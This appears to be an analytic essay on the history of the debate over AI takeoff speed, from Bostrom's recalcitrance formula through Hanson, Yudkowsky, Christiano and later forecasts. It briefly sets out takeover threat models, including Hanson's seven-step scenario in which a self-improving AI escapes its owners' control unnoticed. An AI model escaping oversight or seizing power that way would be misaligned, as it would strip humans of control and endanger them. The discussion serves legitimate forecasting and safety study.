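Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Suppose all three quantities start at 1, so that intelligence first rises at a rate of one unit a year. With invented figures for what happens next, each doubling of intelligence takes this long:

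| Optimisation power, as intelligence doubles | Recalcitrance, as intelligence doubles | First three doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 1, 2, 4 |
| Halves | Constant | 1.5, 6, 24 |
| Constant | Halves | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Doubles | Constant | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Doubles | Doubles | 1, 2, 4 |
| Doubles | Halves | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

The fifth row is the main problem for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion. In it, the AI does all its own research and gets better at it, but the research becomes harder at the same rate, so the result is the same as in the first row, where a fixed team of humans does all the work.

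Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise in two stages. Human-level AI would first attract money and researchers. The project would then reach the "crossover", after which the system would drive most of its own improvement and each gain would help it make more. He thought recalcitrance might be low at this point because one last insight could make a nearly finished design work, a machine that had just learned to understand text could read the whole internet, and a project could buy many times more hardware. He concluded that a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, or a moderate one, lasting months to years, was more likely than one lasting decades or centuries.

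Grace thought the case was weak but did not call its conclusion false. She expected a project to have used up most of the cheap hardware and readable text on its way to human level, leaving little for a sudden jump afterwards. One reader suggested that a system below some threshold might be unable to read, but then the threshold needs explaining. The idea of a last missing insight applies equally well to any other technology, and Grace thought such events were rare on a large scale.

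Grace was most doubtful about the crossover, the point at which an AI project supplies most of its own inputs. Before then, the project's improvements do little to speed up its further progress. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its labour, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. *Superintelligence 6* contains no estimate from Bostrom of how near the crossover is, and more money may not bring it closer. In a quick check of one example, renewable energy, Grace found surprisingly little sign in the curves of technical progress of the sharp rise in government funding around 1980.

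### Hanson's reply: innovation comes in small lumps

In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected to what he called a local explosion, in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from weaker than one person to strong enough to take over the world. He had little objection to rapid growth itself. Bostrom had drawn the project's abilities as a steep curve crossing a flat line for the rest of civilisation. Hanson asked "what exactly gives one small project such a huge advantage" when everybody else is also trying to innovate.

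His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is an average of abilities across many mental tasks.
2. Most such tasks use many separate mental tools, or modules.
3. A system that is better at innovating across the board therefore needs better versions of thousands of modules.
4. That is more innovation than a project the size of the ones that built nuclear weapons could produce.

He compared the idea to that of somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and involves iron, and pictures a blacksmith forging "an industry" and threatening the town with it.

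Hanson's argument depends mainly on the second and third steps, which he supported partly from his own experience. In nine years as an AI researcher, ending two decades earlier, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. His point about feedback does not depend on that experience. If better software makes it easier to write more software, it also helps the project's rivals, unless the project keeps the software secret and loses the revenue it could have used to grow. Bostrom's formula has no term for rivals, so it does not address this objection. However, Hanson was arguing against a takeover within weeks, and Bostrom's moderate takeoff allows a project years.

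In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky said that recent progress in Go had confirmed his predictions. Hanson replied, also on Overcoming Bias, with an argument about lumpiness, meaning how much of total progress comes in a few large pieces. He said a firm can do very well out of one secret innovation, because a single product may depend on it. A nation combines so many products that no single innovation makes much difference, and a nation that stopped sharing with others would hurt itself badly. Hanson thought a Go program was an ordinary product, while human-level AI would have a range of abilities more like a nation's than a firm's.

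Hanson also said he would change his mind if a dataset of software projects showed that AI innovations are unusually general and come in unusually large lumps. He did not have a dataset showing the opposite. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cited research on innovation and the pattern of citations to academic papers, neither of which looks lumpy. Citations measure attention, however, and a few big innovations among thousands of small ones would be compatible with that record. One big innovation might be enough for a local explosion if rivals were slow to copy it.

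### AlphaGo Zero

On 18 October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program AlphaGo. The original had first learned from expert human games and used one neural network to pick out moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned by playing itself. In each position the network picked out promising moves, and the program searched ahead from them, usually finding a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves chosen by the search, and the improved network guided the next round of games.

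According to *truth from zero* (2017), the program's only inputs were the rules of Go and some symmetries of the board, and its measured rating was 5185, over 1,500 points above the best human. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1,500 points below an opponent should expect to win about one game in 5,600.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that three features of the result supported his side. The system reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play, without using centuries of human knowledge about Go, the kind of content Hanson thought decisive. A single laboratory built it from a simple design, without a market of specialised suppliers. Within two years, Go programs had gone from posing no serious challenge to professionals to playing far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky added that he had lost money betting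 against AlphaGo because progress had been faster than even he expected.

Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools that outperform people. Computers sort lists better than people do, for example, and linear regression often predicts better. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but thought it was little evidence on whether a handful of them would be enough for the whole range of human work. He expected broad systems to need complicated combinations of many tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture. He thought the complexity of the broadest and most capable systems would be better evidence. He granted that neither view would be easy to disprove.

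Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange about whether content or architecture matters more. Humans had built up a large stock of expertise in Go, and a simple learning method did better without it. Hanson replied by narrowing his claim to broad abilities, which one board game could not test. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate all the experience it needs, which a doctor or a manager cannot do.

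The speed of AlphaGo's progress is harder to interpret. Slate Star Codex recounts Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to the best, and that Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. Hardware accounts for part of AlphaGo's jump. The single-machine version of the original program used eight graphics processors. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* estimates that with only one, it would have been slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, or possibly no stronger.

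AlphaGo Zero also improved itself only in a limited sense. Each round of play produced a better player, but the learning procedure, which DeepMind's engineers had written, stayed the same. In Yudkowsky's terms from 2008, this resembled evolution producing better cats without the cats improving the process of evolution.

### The missing measurement

These restatements made the argument much easier to check. Chalmers's version let sceptics reject one inequality instead of the whole idea, and Yudkowsky's reactor analogy separated the size of each gain from the time it takes. Bostrom's formula shows that evidence of more effort can't predict the speed of a takeoff without evidence about difficulty. There was less progress on locality, because only Hanson had proposed a test and nobody had run it.

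Almost all the available numbers described how well programs performed. In January 2018, readers of Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) were disputing which scale to use for progress in chess, the difficulty that Ord's example illustrates. Any such scale measures G, the ability to play chess, whereas the proportionality thesis is about G′, the ability to build a better player. In 2017, human engineers still did nearly all of that work.

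## Sudden or gradual: how the question was redefined, 2018–2021

In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging a takeoff by its effect on world output, which economists already measure. Bostrom's formula had tracked the intelligence of a single system, which nobody had a scale to measure. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. He expected a slow takeoff, though according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

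### How fast a slow takeoff is

World output now grows by nearly 3 percent a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19 percent a year. If output grows by 10, 15, 20 and 35 percent in successive years and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff is slow, because output has already slightly more than doubled over the first four years. If it grows by 3, 4, 5 and 6 percent before doubling in the fifth, the takeoff is fast, because output has risen by only 19 percent in total over the first four years.

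Suppose A in the growth equation stands for world output instead of AI software, and p is 2. Successive doublings might then take eight, four, two and one years. This counts as a slow takeoff, yet output grows eightfold in the seven years after the first of these doublings, and the equation makes it infinite a year later. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2023) reports that the researcher Tom Davidson thinks "slow" is a misnomer. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

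Christiano's test can also classify perfectly continuous growth as "fast". Every curve that the growth equation produces is smooth, but when p is above 3, the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling has finished. The test leaves locality open too, because it uses total world output, and one company could own most of the new production.

History may contain one fast takeoff, on a much longer timescale. In an analysis for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without first completing a doubling over a period four times as long. The most likely case is the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC. It probably had no 24,000-year doubling before it, though the records are sparse. Farming was also one of the transitions Hanson based his forecast on, so a takeoff that failed Christiano's test would have a loose precedent.

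### Why worse versions usually come first

Christiano's case has two premises. The first is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so somebody usually builds it first. The second is that an AI slightly worse than a world-changing one would change the world nearly as much, which gives investors a strong reason to fund the worse version. If a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker AI that transforms the economy, and earned enormous profits for six months.

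He applied the same reasoning to the feedback loop. AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already speed up research. Growth should therefore pass through the intermediate rates instead of skipping them.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021, in a chat log published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that precursors exist but denied that they have nearly the same effect. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, transforms society.

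On self-improvement, Yudkowsky went back to k, the multiplication factor from Fermi's reactor, and said that a system at 0.999 behaves very differently from one at 1.001. That is true in the long run, but gains also add up when k is below 1. One initial improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. A system just below the threshold would already be a powerful research tool, as Christiano's argument requires, provided that k rose slowly enough for anyone to use it.

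Yudkowsky guessed that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it. He reasoned that people went from being poor at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, an instant by the standards of evolution.

Alexander found this hard to believe. It seemed to require AI that helps researchers a little, then a long gap in which better AI brings no further help, then superintelligence. He saw no particular evidence for such a gap. He suspected that in some laboratories interns already do much of the work and depend on a brilliant professor for the rest, so it should be possible for AI to do two-thirds of the research without being able to do all of it.

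### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold was still the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Natural selection favoured humans who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brain was general enough to do nuclear physics too, though that skill was never selected for. Since evolution can add only so many genes in the roughly seven million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor, Yudkowsky concluded that some fairly small change to a mind can open up many abilities together. An AI project might find such a change too.

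Alexander scaled evolutionary time to the history of AI, a comparison he called very forced. Seven million years is about 1.4 percent of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year, which leaves no time for a four-year doubling between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI.

Christiano replied that chimpanzees were never under much selection for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them far better at these things could have gone unused for a long time. He argued that AI companies profit from making their systems useful, so they will look for such changes and adopt them early. Alexander compared chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump suddenly, but only because management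 had overlooked something obvious.

This reply weakens the chimpanzee case as evidence for a jump, and it persuaded Alexander not to give the case much weight. But it doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had explained away the one known example of general intelligence and then gone back to assuming smooth progress by default, without saying what the curve for AI would look like.

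Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the discussion in a second conversation, with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, published as Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021). Christiano thought brain size, or changes that usually go with it, explained most of the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among humans, he put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, at an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky objected that most people with such scores probably have damaged brains rather than small ones. He also asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, are not more intelligent than we are. Large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than apes could, but never evolved them. He took this as further support for his 2013 argument that better algorithms had to come first.

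Christiano accepted that algorithms had improved since the dinosaurs, but argued that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate among both primates and birds, so whatever made larger brains worthwhile seemed to be in place well before humans split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky then said his model did not strictly require a major innovation after that split, though he expected many smaller changes to brain circuitry. This concession is important because, if the decisive algorithms came earlier, the human lead is mainly evidence that enlarging a good design makes it more capable, and much weaker evidence that one last insight causes a jump in capability.

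Yudkowsky also said it would support his side if language models like GPT stopped improving as they got larger and needed a new architecture to go much further.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Both men kept citing inventions that supported their arguments, though AI Impacts had already studied a larger set. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends (38 by the count in her summary). For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and worked out how many years of progress had arrived at once. If the record height for buildings had been rising by a metre a year and a new building added 120 metres, that would be a 120-year discontinuity.

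Grace called a discontinuity large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if she judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events met both conditions, including these:

| Event | Measure | Earlier record | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 13 metres | 62.5 metres |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | About 1 mile | 25 miles |
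| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Average speed across the Atlantic | That of the fastest liner | About four times as fast |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power relative to TNT | About 2, up from 0.5 a thousand years earlier | About 4,500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | About 30 kelvin | Over 90 kelvin |

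The other five were the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental missile. Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of a trend, but the earlier data were too unclear for that to mean much.

About 32 percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because it suspected they contained jumps, and it paid people for suggestions, so this can't be the rate for technology in general. Grace treats the figure as at best an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

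The causes of the jumps are more useful to the debate than the percentage. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they could not cross the Atlantic nonstop until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were much faster than ships. A ballistic missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross it. These are good examples of Yudkowsky's thresholds, where gradual progress on one measure, such as range, becomes a sudden jump on another, such as the speed of an Atlantic crossing. But Grace adds that anyone following the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump.

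Jumps were also more common on narrow measures. Trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, averaged about two large jumps each, compared with 0.3 for all other trends. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but not clearly a cheaper way to destroy things. This favours Christiano's view, since world output is about as broad a measure of value as there is.

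The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the warships used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and against that trend the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. A researcher who assumes exponential growth may therefore record a jump where growth was already accelerating, and whether AI progress will accelerate is the point in dispute.

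The study included only two AI trends. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which was based on a short record.

### Secrets and investment

Yudkowsky doubted that investors would fund the intermediate steps. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that people could find out but that few yet know. If the path to powerful AI is such a secret, one project could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor both came from the edges of large fields, and total spending on transport or weapons was a poor predictor of either.

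Christiano thought big jumps occur where few people are working. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021 and expected this to rise into the trillions. He reasoned that with that much money at stake, competitors would already have tried most promising ideas. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

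They tested this on Go. According to Christiano and colleagues, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's best program was some 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in about five. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware and allowed for self-play inflating the ratings. He first estimated that the program was five or six years ahead of schedule but settled on about ten, AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. He still thought the jump was unremarkable, because DeepMind had put a large team on a problem that had previously attracted very little investment.

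In *Foom and Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) makes another case for a jump, arguing that a smooth takeoff needs some bottleneck that takes as long to remove as the takeoff lasts. An ingredient that would easily make AI far more capable may not be what limits progress, but then something else must be. In 2021, Christiano had suggested that the bottleneck would be skilled labour, which he expected to run short once money was plentiful. AIs that do research would relieve that shortage, so his view depends on their doing so gradually.

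### Two years or two hours

In the conversation with Cotra, Christiano suggested capturing the disagreement in a graph of the estimated time each AI would take to go foom without human help. He guessed that this time halves every year. An AI that needs two years would then appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours, so the slower one would have finished long before the faster one existed.

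Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. He didn't think GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would ever go foom, however long it ran. Cotra suggested that both men expected the time an AI would need to go foom to drop from infinity to a finite number, and that Yudkowsky expected a small number while Christiano expected a large one that would keep shrinking. This framing is more precise than "sudden or gradual", although nobody could plot how the time would actually change.

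Christiano also described the fastest takeoff he found plausible. In this scenario, AI output doubles every year while humans do the research. Once AI takes over the research, the doublings take six months, then three, and so on. AI has little effect on the physical economy until after what he called a "software-only singularity". He thought this unlikely but coherent. It would fail his own test because economic output would barely have grown beforehand, even though AI software had improved continuously.

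### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to commit to forecasts. By then, Yudkowsky thought that events had gone even further from Hanson's view than he himself had predicted, and he often cited AlphaGo and GPT-3 as surprises for people who reasoned like Christiano. Christiano answered that he had not found AlphaGo especially surprising, and that anyone claiming credit for such results should say beforehand what to expect.

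World output could not settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI's benefits from showing up in the figures. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the remaining delay is mostly bureaucracy. His main forecast was ordinary growth until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He was confident that the four-year doubling of output Christiano predicted would never happen, but he could not collect on a bet against it because everyone would be dead by the time he won. Christiano thought factories, solar panels and data centres could grow enormously even if housing and medicine did not.

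Christiano and Yudkowsky next considered a bet on the income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano predicted a modest start, perhaps below $10 million a year, followed by a doubling every year. Yudkowsky was willing to consider betting on any other outcome, but neither would have been surprised if Codex had stagnated. A jump in Codex's abilities also might not show up in its income, because programmers take time to adopt a tool and competition can lower its price.

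In a November 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky proposed EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, as a test. He thought its reported results, if true, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI. A few weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had pointed out a small piece of evidence in Christiano's favour. These exchanges did not produce a bet on takeoff. Christiano had a point that a theory is very hard to score if it predicts surprises without specifying where. But a threshold theory is mostly about what happens past the threshold, so it may be true and still offer few early tests.

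### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement in their forecasts of how AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded their odds that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16 percent. Christiano gave an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem, and thought a silver or bronze medal considerably more likely than gold.

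Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the 19 July 2025 announcement that settled the matter. An experimental OpenAI language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. It followed the students' rules, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed the outcome, and a prediction market on the question resolved to yes.

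Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, which earned him one "bit" of credit under the scoring rule they had discussed. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. Under this rule, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano thought even that shift could be too large, because neither of them had considered the question very carefully.

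He had also explained in advance why the result would be weak evidence about takeoff. He had never worked on automated theorem proving and had almost no trend to extrapolate. The field had little investment and little economic importance, so a surprise there would not be evidence against smooth progress in crowded, valuable fields. Yet he also said a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, which is hard to reconcile with those reasons.

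The forecast was about when AI would reach a certain level, whether gradually or suddenly. An AI reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before one reached gold.

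## How the 2008 positions fared after language models

Unlike the Olympiad forecast, the 2008 debate had no agreed odds or deadline, but Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions about what AI would look like before any intelligence explosion. In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, searched the roughly 700 pages of the debate and its follow-ups for predictions that could be checked against later events. For each one, the reviewer asked whether the next 15 years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky.

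### The 2023 scorecard

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, the hand-built store of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky | Holds |
| Which arrives first? | Brain emulation, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, weakly | Holds more firmly |
| Can AI systems share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs converge | Only with great difficulty | Hanson | Holds in part |
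| Do improvements to one system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson | Holds, unless developers keep them secret |
| Does progress need enormous computing power? | Largely | No, algorithms matter far more | Hanson | Holds for the route companies took |
| Does AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | Yes | Very little of it | Unclear | Each was half right |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes, perhaps ten | Unclear | Still unclear |

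The disagreement over Cyc is the easiest to judge. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's facts. Yudkowsky proposed testing such systems by replacing their English words with random strings, and he thought Cyc could then do almost nothing. No leading AI system today relies on Cyc.

On whether AIs could share what they learn, Yudkowsky argued that two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect think in different languages. The reviewer answered that nearly everyone now uses one design, the transformer, and that engineers can adapt a language model to handle images fairly easily. They can even average the internal numbers of two related image generators and get a sensible mixture. Commenters pointed out that averaging works only for models that share a starting point and early training. One sided with Yudkowsky on sharing, because companies mostly train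 each new model from scratch. But another noted that hobbyists were already passing on GPT-4's abilities by training smaller models on its answers, which is now common practice. This is more like teaching a skill than copying it, but it is enough for Hanson's argument about locality, since a rival can catch up without repeating all the leader's work.

The reviewer also sided with Hanson on improvements, because a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. One commenter suspected that this misread Yudkowsky, whose 2008 claim was about changes an AI makes to its own code. As of 2023, nobody had seen an AI do that on its own. The reviewer's judgment also concerns whether an improvement would work in other systems, but a company that finds one can still decline to publish it.

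Yudkowsky did worst on computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power developers used for training runs doubled about every six months, and most of AI's gains depended on that growth. A commenter countered that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers than with today's chips. That may be true, and nobody has shown that human-level AI needs a data centre. But a reader who trusted Yudkowsky would not have expected companies to build so many data centres.

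The reviewer called the question of human knowledge too unclear to score. AlphaGo Zero learned without any, while DeepMind's StarCraft program needed human games to start and GPT-4 learned from a sizeable share of everything people have written. The reviewer also wrongly cited OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2, which learned by playing against itself. Hanson was right that the content matters. But a general learning method absorbed it within months, without anyone entering it piece by piece, so the need for it did little to slow AI down. It also gave no one a lasting lead, since much of the same text was available to every company.

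Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists only about six landmark insights on the way to current language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Such a short list favours Yudkowsky. But the progress took seventy years and many institutions, with numerous small refinements in between, which is how Hanson said technology works.

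The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall and concluded that the ideas he borrowed from economics had led to better predictions than the ones Yudkowsky devised for the purpose. Several commenters preferred Yudkowsky. Another said that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than forecasting if people still argue about how it turned out after its date has passed. My own reservation is that none of the scorecard's seven questions covers whether AI research speeds up once AI does it, so the scorecard may not bear on foom at all.

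### Yudkowsky's reassessment and Ngo's criticism

Yudkowsky agrees that deep learning surprised him. In September 2021, in comments on notes by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, he wrote that it had scaled up and generalised much earlier and faster than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He did not find this reassuring, because if AI could become general without the deep insights he had thought necessary, reality could be more extreme than that picture.

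Yudkowsky separated two claims that the 2008 debate had run together. First, he was confident that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would go on to make itself superintelligent. He thought von Neumann himself could very likely do the same if he could think at high speed, read his own source code and test altered copies of himself. Second, he thought there might be an earlier stretch where AI improves a great deal just because people make it larger. He suggested calling this stretch a slide, which could lead to what Tallinn had called the edge, where self-improvement takes over. On this account, deep learning is a slide, and a long slide does not make the edge any safer. Tallinn replied that the edge could not be extremely sharp, because it would be odd for evolution to have left humans exactly on it.

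The distinction keeps the claim of danger but gives up Yudkowsky's 2008 expectation that AI progress would be either nearly flat or explosive, with little in between. Since 2012, AI has spent well over a decade between those extremes, improving quickly while people did most of the research.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, challenged Yudkowsky on this in 2021. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, without allowing for how messy such abstractions become in practice. He thought this had led Yudkowsky to predict a jump from very little recursive self-improvement to a great deal, with hardly any time in between for people to learn and prepare. Ngo saw the same mistake in Yudkowsky's newer argument that capable AIs will relentlessly pursue goals.

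Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed recursion was how AI would reach human-level generality, so finding another way to reach it was not strong evidence against his view of recursion. Ngo answered that a deep theory should still make new, testable predictions. Yudkowsky said there were only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and that people who refuse to reason from them end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

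Ngo had the stronger argument here. Recursive self-improvement was the main reason Yudkowsky gave for expecting no gradual climb, even if he never meant it to explain how AI would reach human level. When Ngo asked for specifics, Yudkowsky said he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars, but Waymo was selling driverless rides in San Francisco by 2024. This failed prediction is the kind of test Ngo was asking for, though it is weak evidence about what happens once AI passes human level.

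### Hanson's later position

Hanson has changed his mind less, and mostly about timing. When AI Impacts interviewed him in 2019, he thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, since people would understand the problem better later. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) quotes his restated view that the next great economic transition will come sometime in the next few centuries and last roughly a decade, after which the economy will double every few months or faster. In 2008 he had thought the transition would take a few years at most, and would be well overdue if it hadn't happened within a century.

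In July 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, a software engineer who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira's *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* presents the event as a sequel to the 2008 debate and gives his own probability of an AI catastrophe as about 50 percent and Hanson's as below 1 percent. According to Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), Hanson judges AI by the share of jobs it can do more cheaply than people. On that measure, he found it "not at all crazy" that humans would still do some jobs better in 2100.

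Hanson reached his low figure by breaking the foom scenario into seven assumptions: a weak system improves itself by many orders of magnitude, nobody notices and stops it, its abilities are broad, it has goals and acts on them, it escapes its owners' control, its values drift from its makers', and no other AI opposes it. If each has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that all seven hold is less than 1 percent. Shapira objected that they are not independent, because a system that improves that fast would also be harder to monitor and to oppose. If the first assumption has a 50 percent chance and each of the others then has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all seven hold is about 27 percent.

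Hanson and Shapira also disagreed about what makes growth fast. Hanson said the spread of innovations usually matters more than their invention. Shapira argued that a new idea could spread inside a single giant AI in under a millisecond, which is a good reason to expect fast growth even on Hanson's theory. But this assumes that one AI is already far ahead, and Hanson expected billions of AIs at similar levels to keep one another in check, as competing companies do now.

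Hanson said he would start to worry if job automation and the revenue of the companies supplying it started growing noticeably faster. Shapira thought this warning would come too late. He compared people to tigers watching the Industrial Revolution, which might have seen the trend but could not have evolved in time to respond. Hanson pointed out that tigers have no institutions for monitoring threats or coordinating a response. By February 2026, Shapira was reporting in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* that coding agents finished in thirty minutes what would have taken him a weekend. This is only one engineer's experience, but it is the kind of evidence Hanson had asked for.

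### How far the 2025 book depends on foom

Yudkowsky's public case no longer leads with foom. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier complained that the book relies on a fast takeoff but spends only two sentences of its introduction on it. She thought the book's claim that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test" depends on a fast takeoff, because people can learn from the failures of weaker systems if AI improves continuously.

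Yudkowsky denied that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. In a LessWrong discussion of the review *More Was Possible*, Vaniver (2025) noted that the book's own story works without one. Its fictional AI, Sable, decides not to improve itself yet because it can't ensure that the result would share its goals. Another participant quoted the book's supplementary material, which describes rapid self-improvement as "decently likely" but unnecessary to the argument. The argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people.

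In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that her formulation had been too extreme. She still held that the scenario makes no sense without a radical discontinuity between the first AI of this kind and earlier systems.

Both sides have a point, but about different claims. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be dangerous however slowly it arrived, so the basic warning doesn't depend on foom. The claim that disaster is nearly certain is harder to defend without foom, because it requires that people learn too little from weaker AIs and that no comparable AI is around to resist the first dangerous one. Both are much more likely after a sudden, local jump. Someone can still consider catastrophe a serious risk without expecting foom. Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026), gives catastrophe a 50 percent chance but foom only 10 percent.

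### Byrnes's foom without recursion

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, keeps the sudden, local jump but drops self-improvement as its cause. He does not think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects the jump to come from an undiscovered method that is closer to the learning algorithm of the human brain.

Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the brain. Its design fits into a fairly small genome, and people with that same design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes argues that language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but less able to produce ideas where people have none to imitate. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before it could do anything impressive, and once it could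 reach human level, a little more work would take it far beyond.

Byrnes guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over zero to two years. Training might need a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022, so tens of thousands of groups could afford it. He expects recalcitrance, in Bostrom's formula, to be so low that intelligence would rise sharply without any increase in optimisation power. AI could then improve itself further, but the critical part would already be over.

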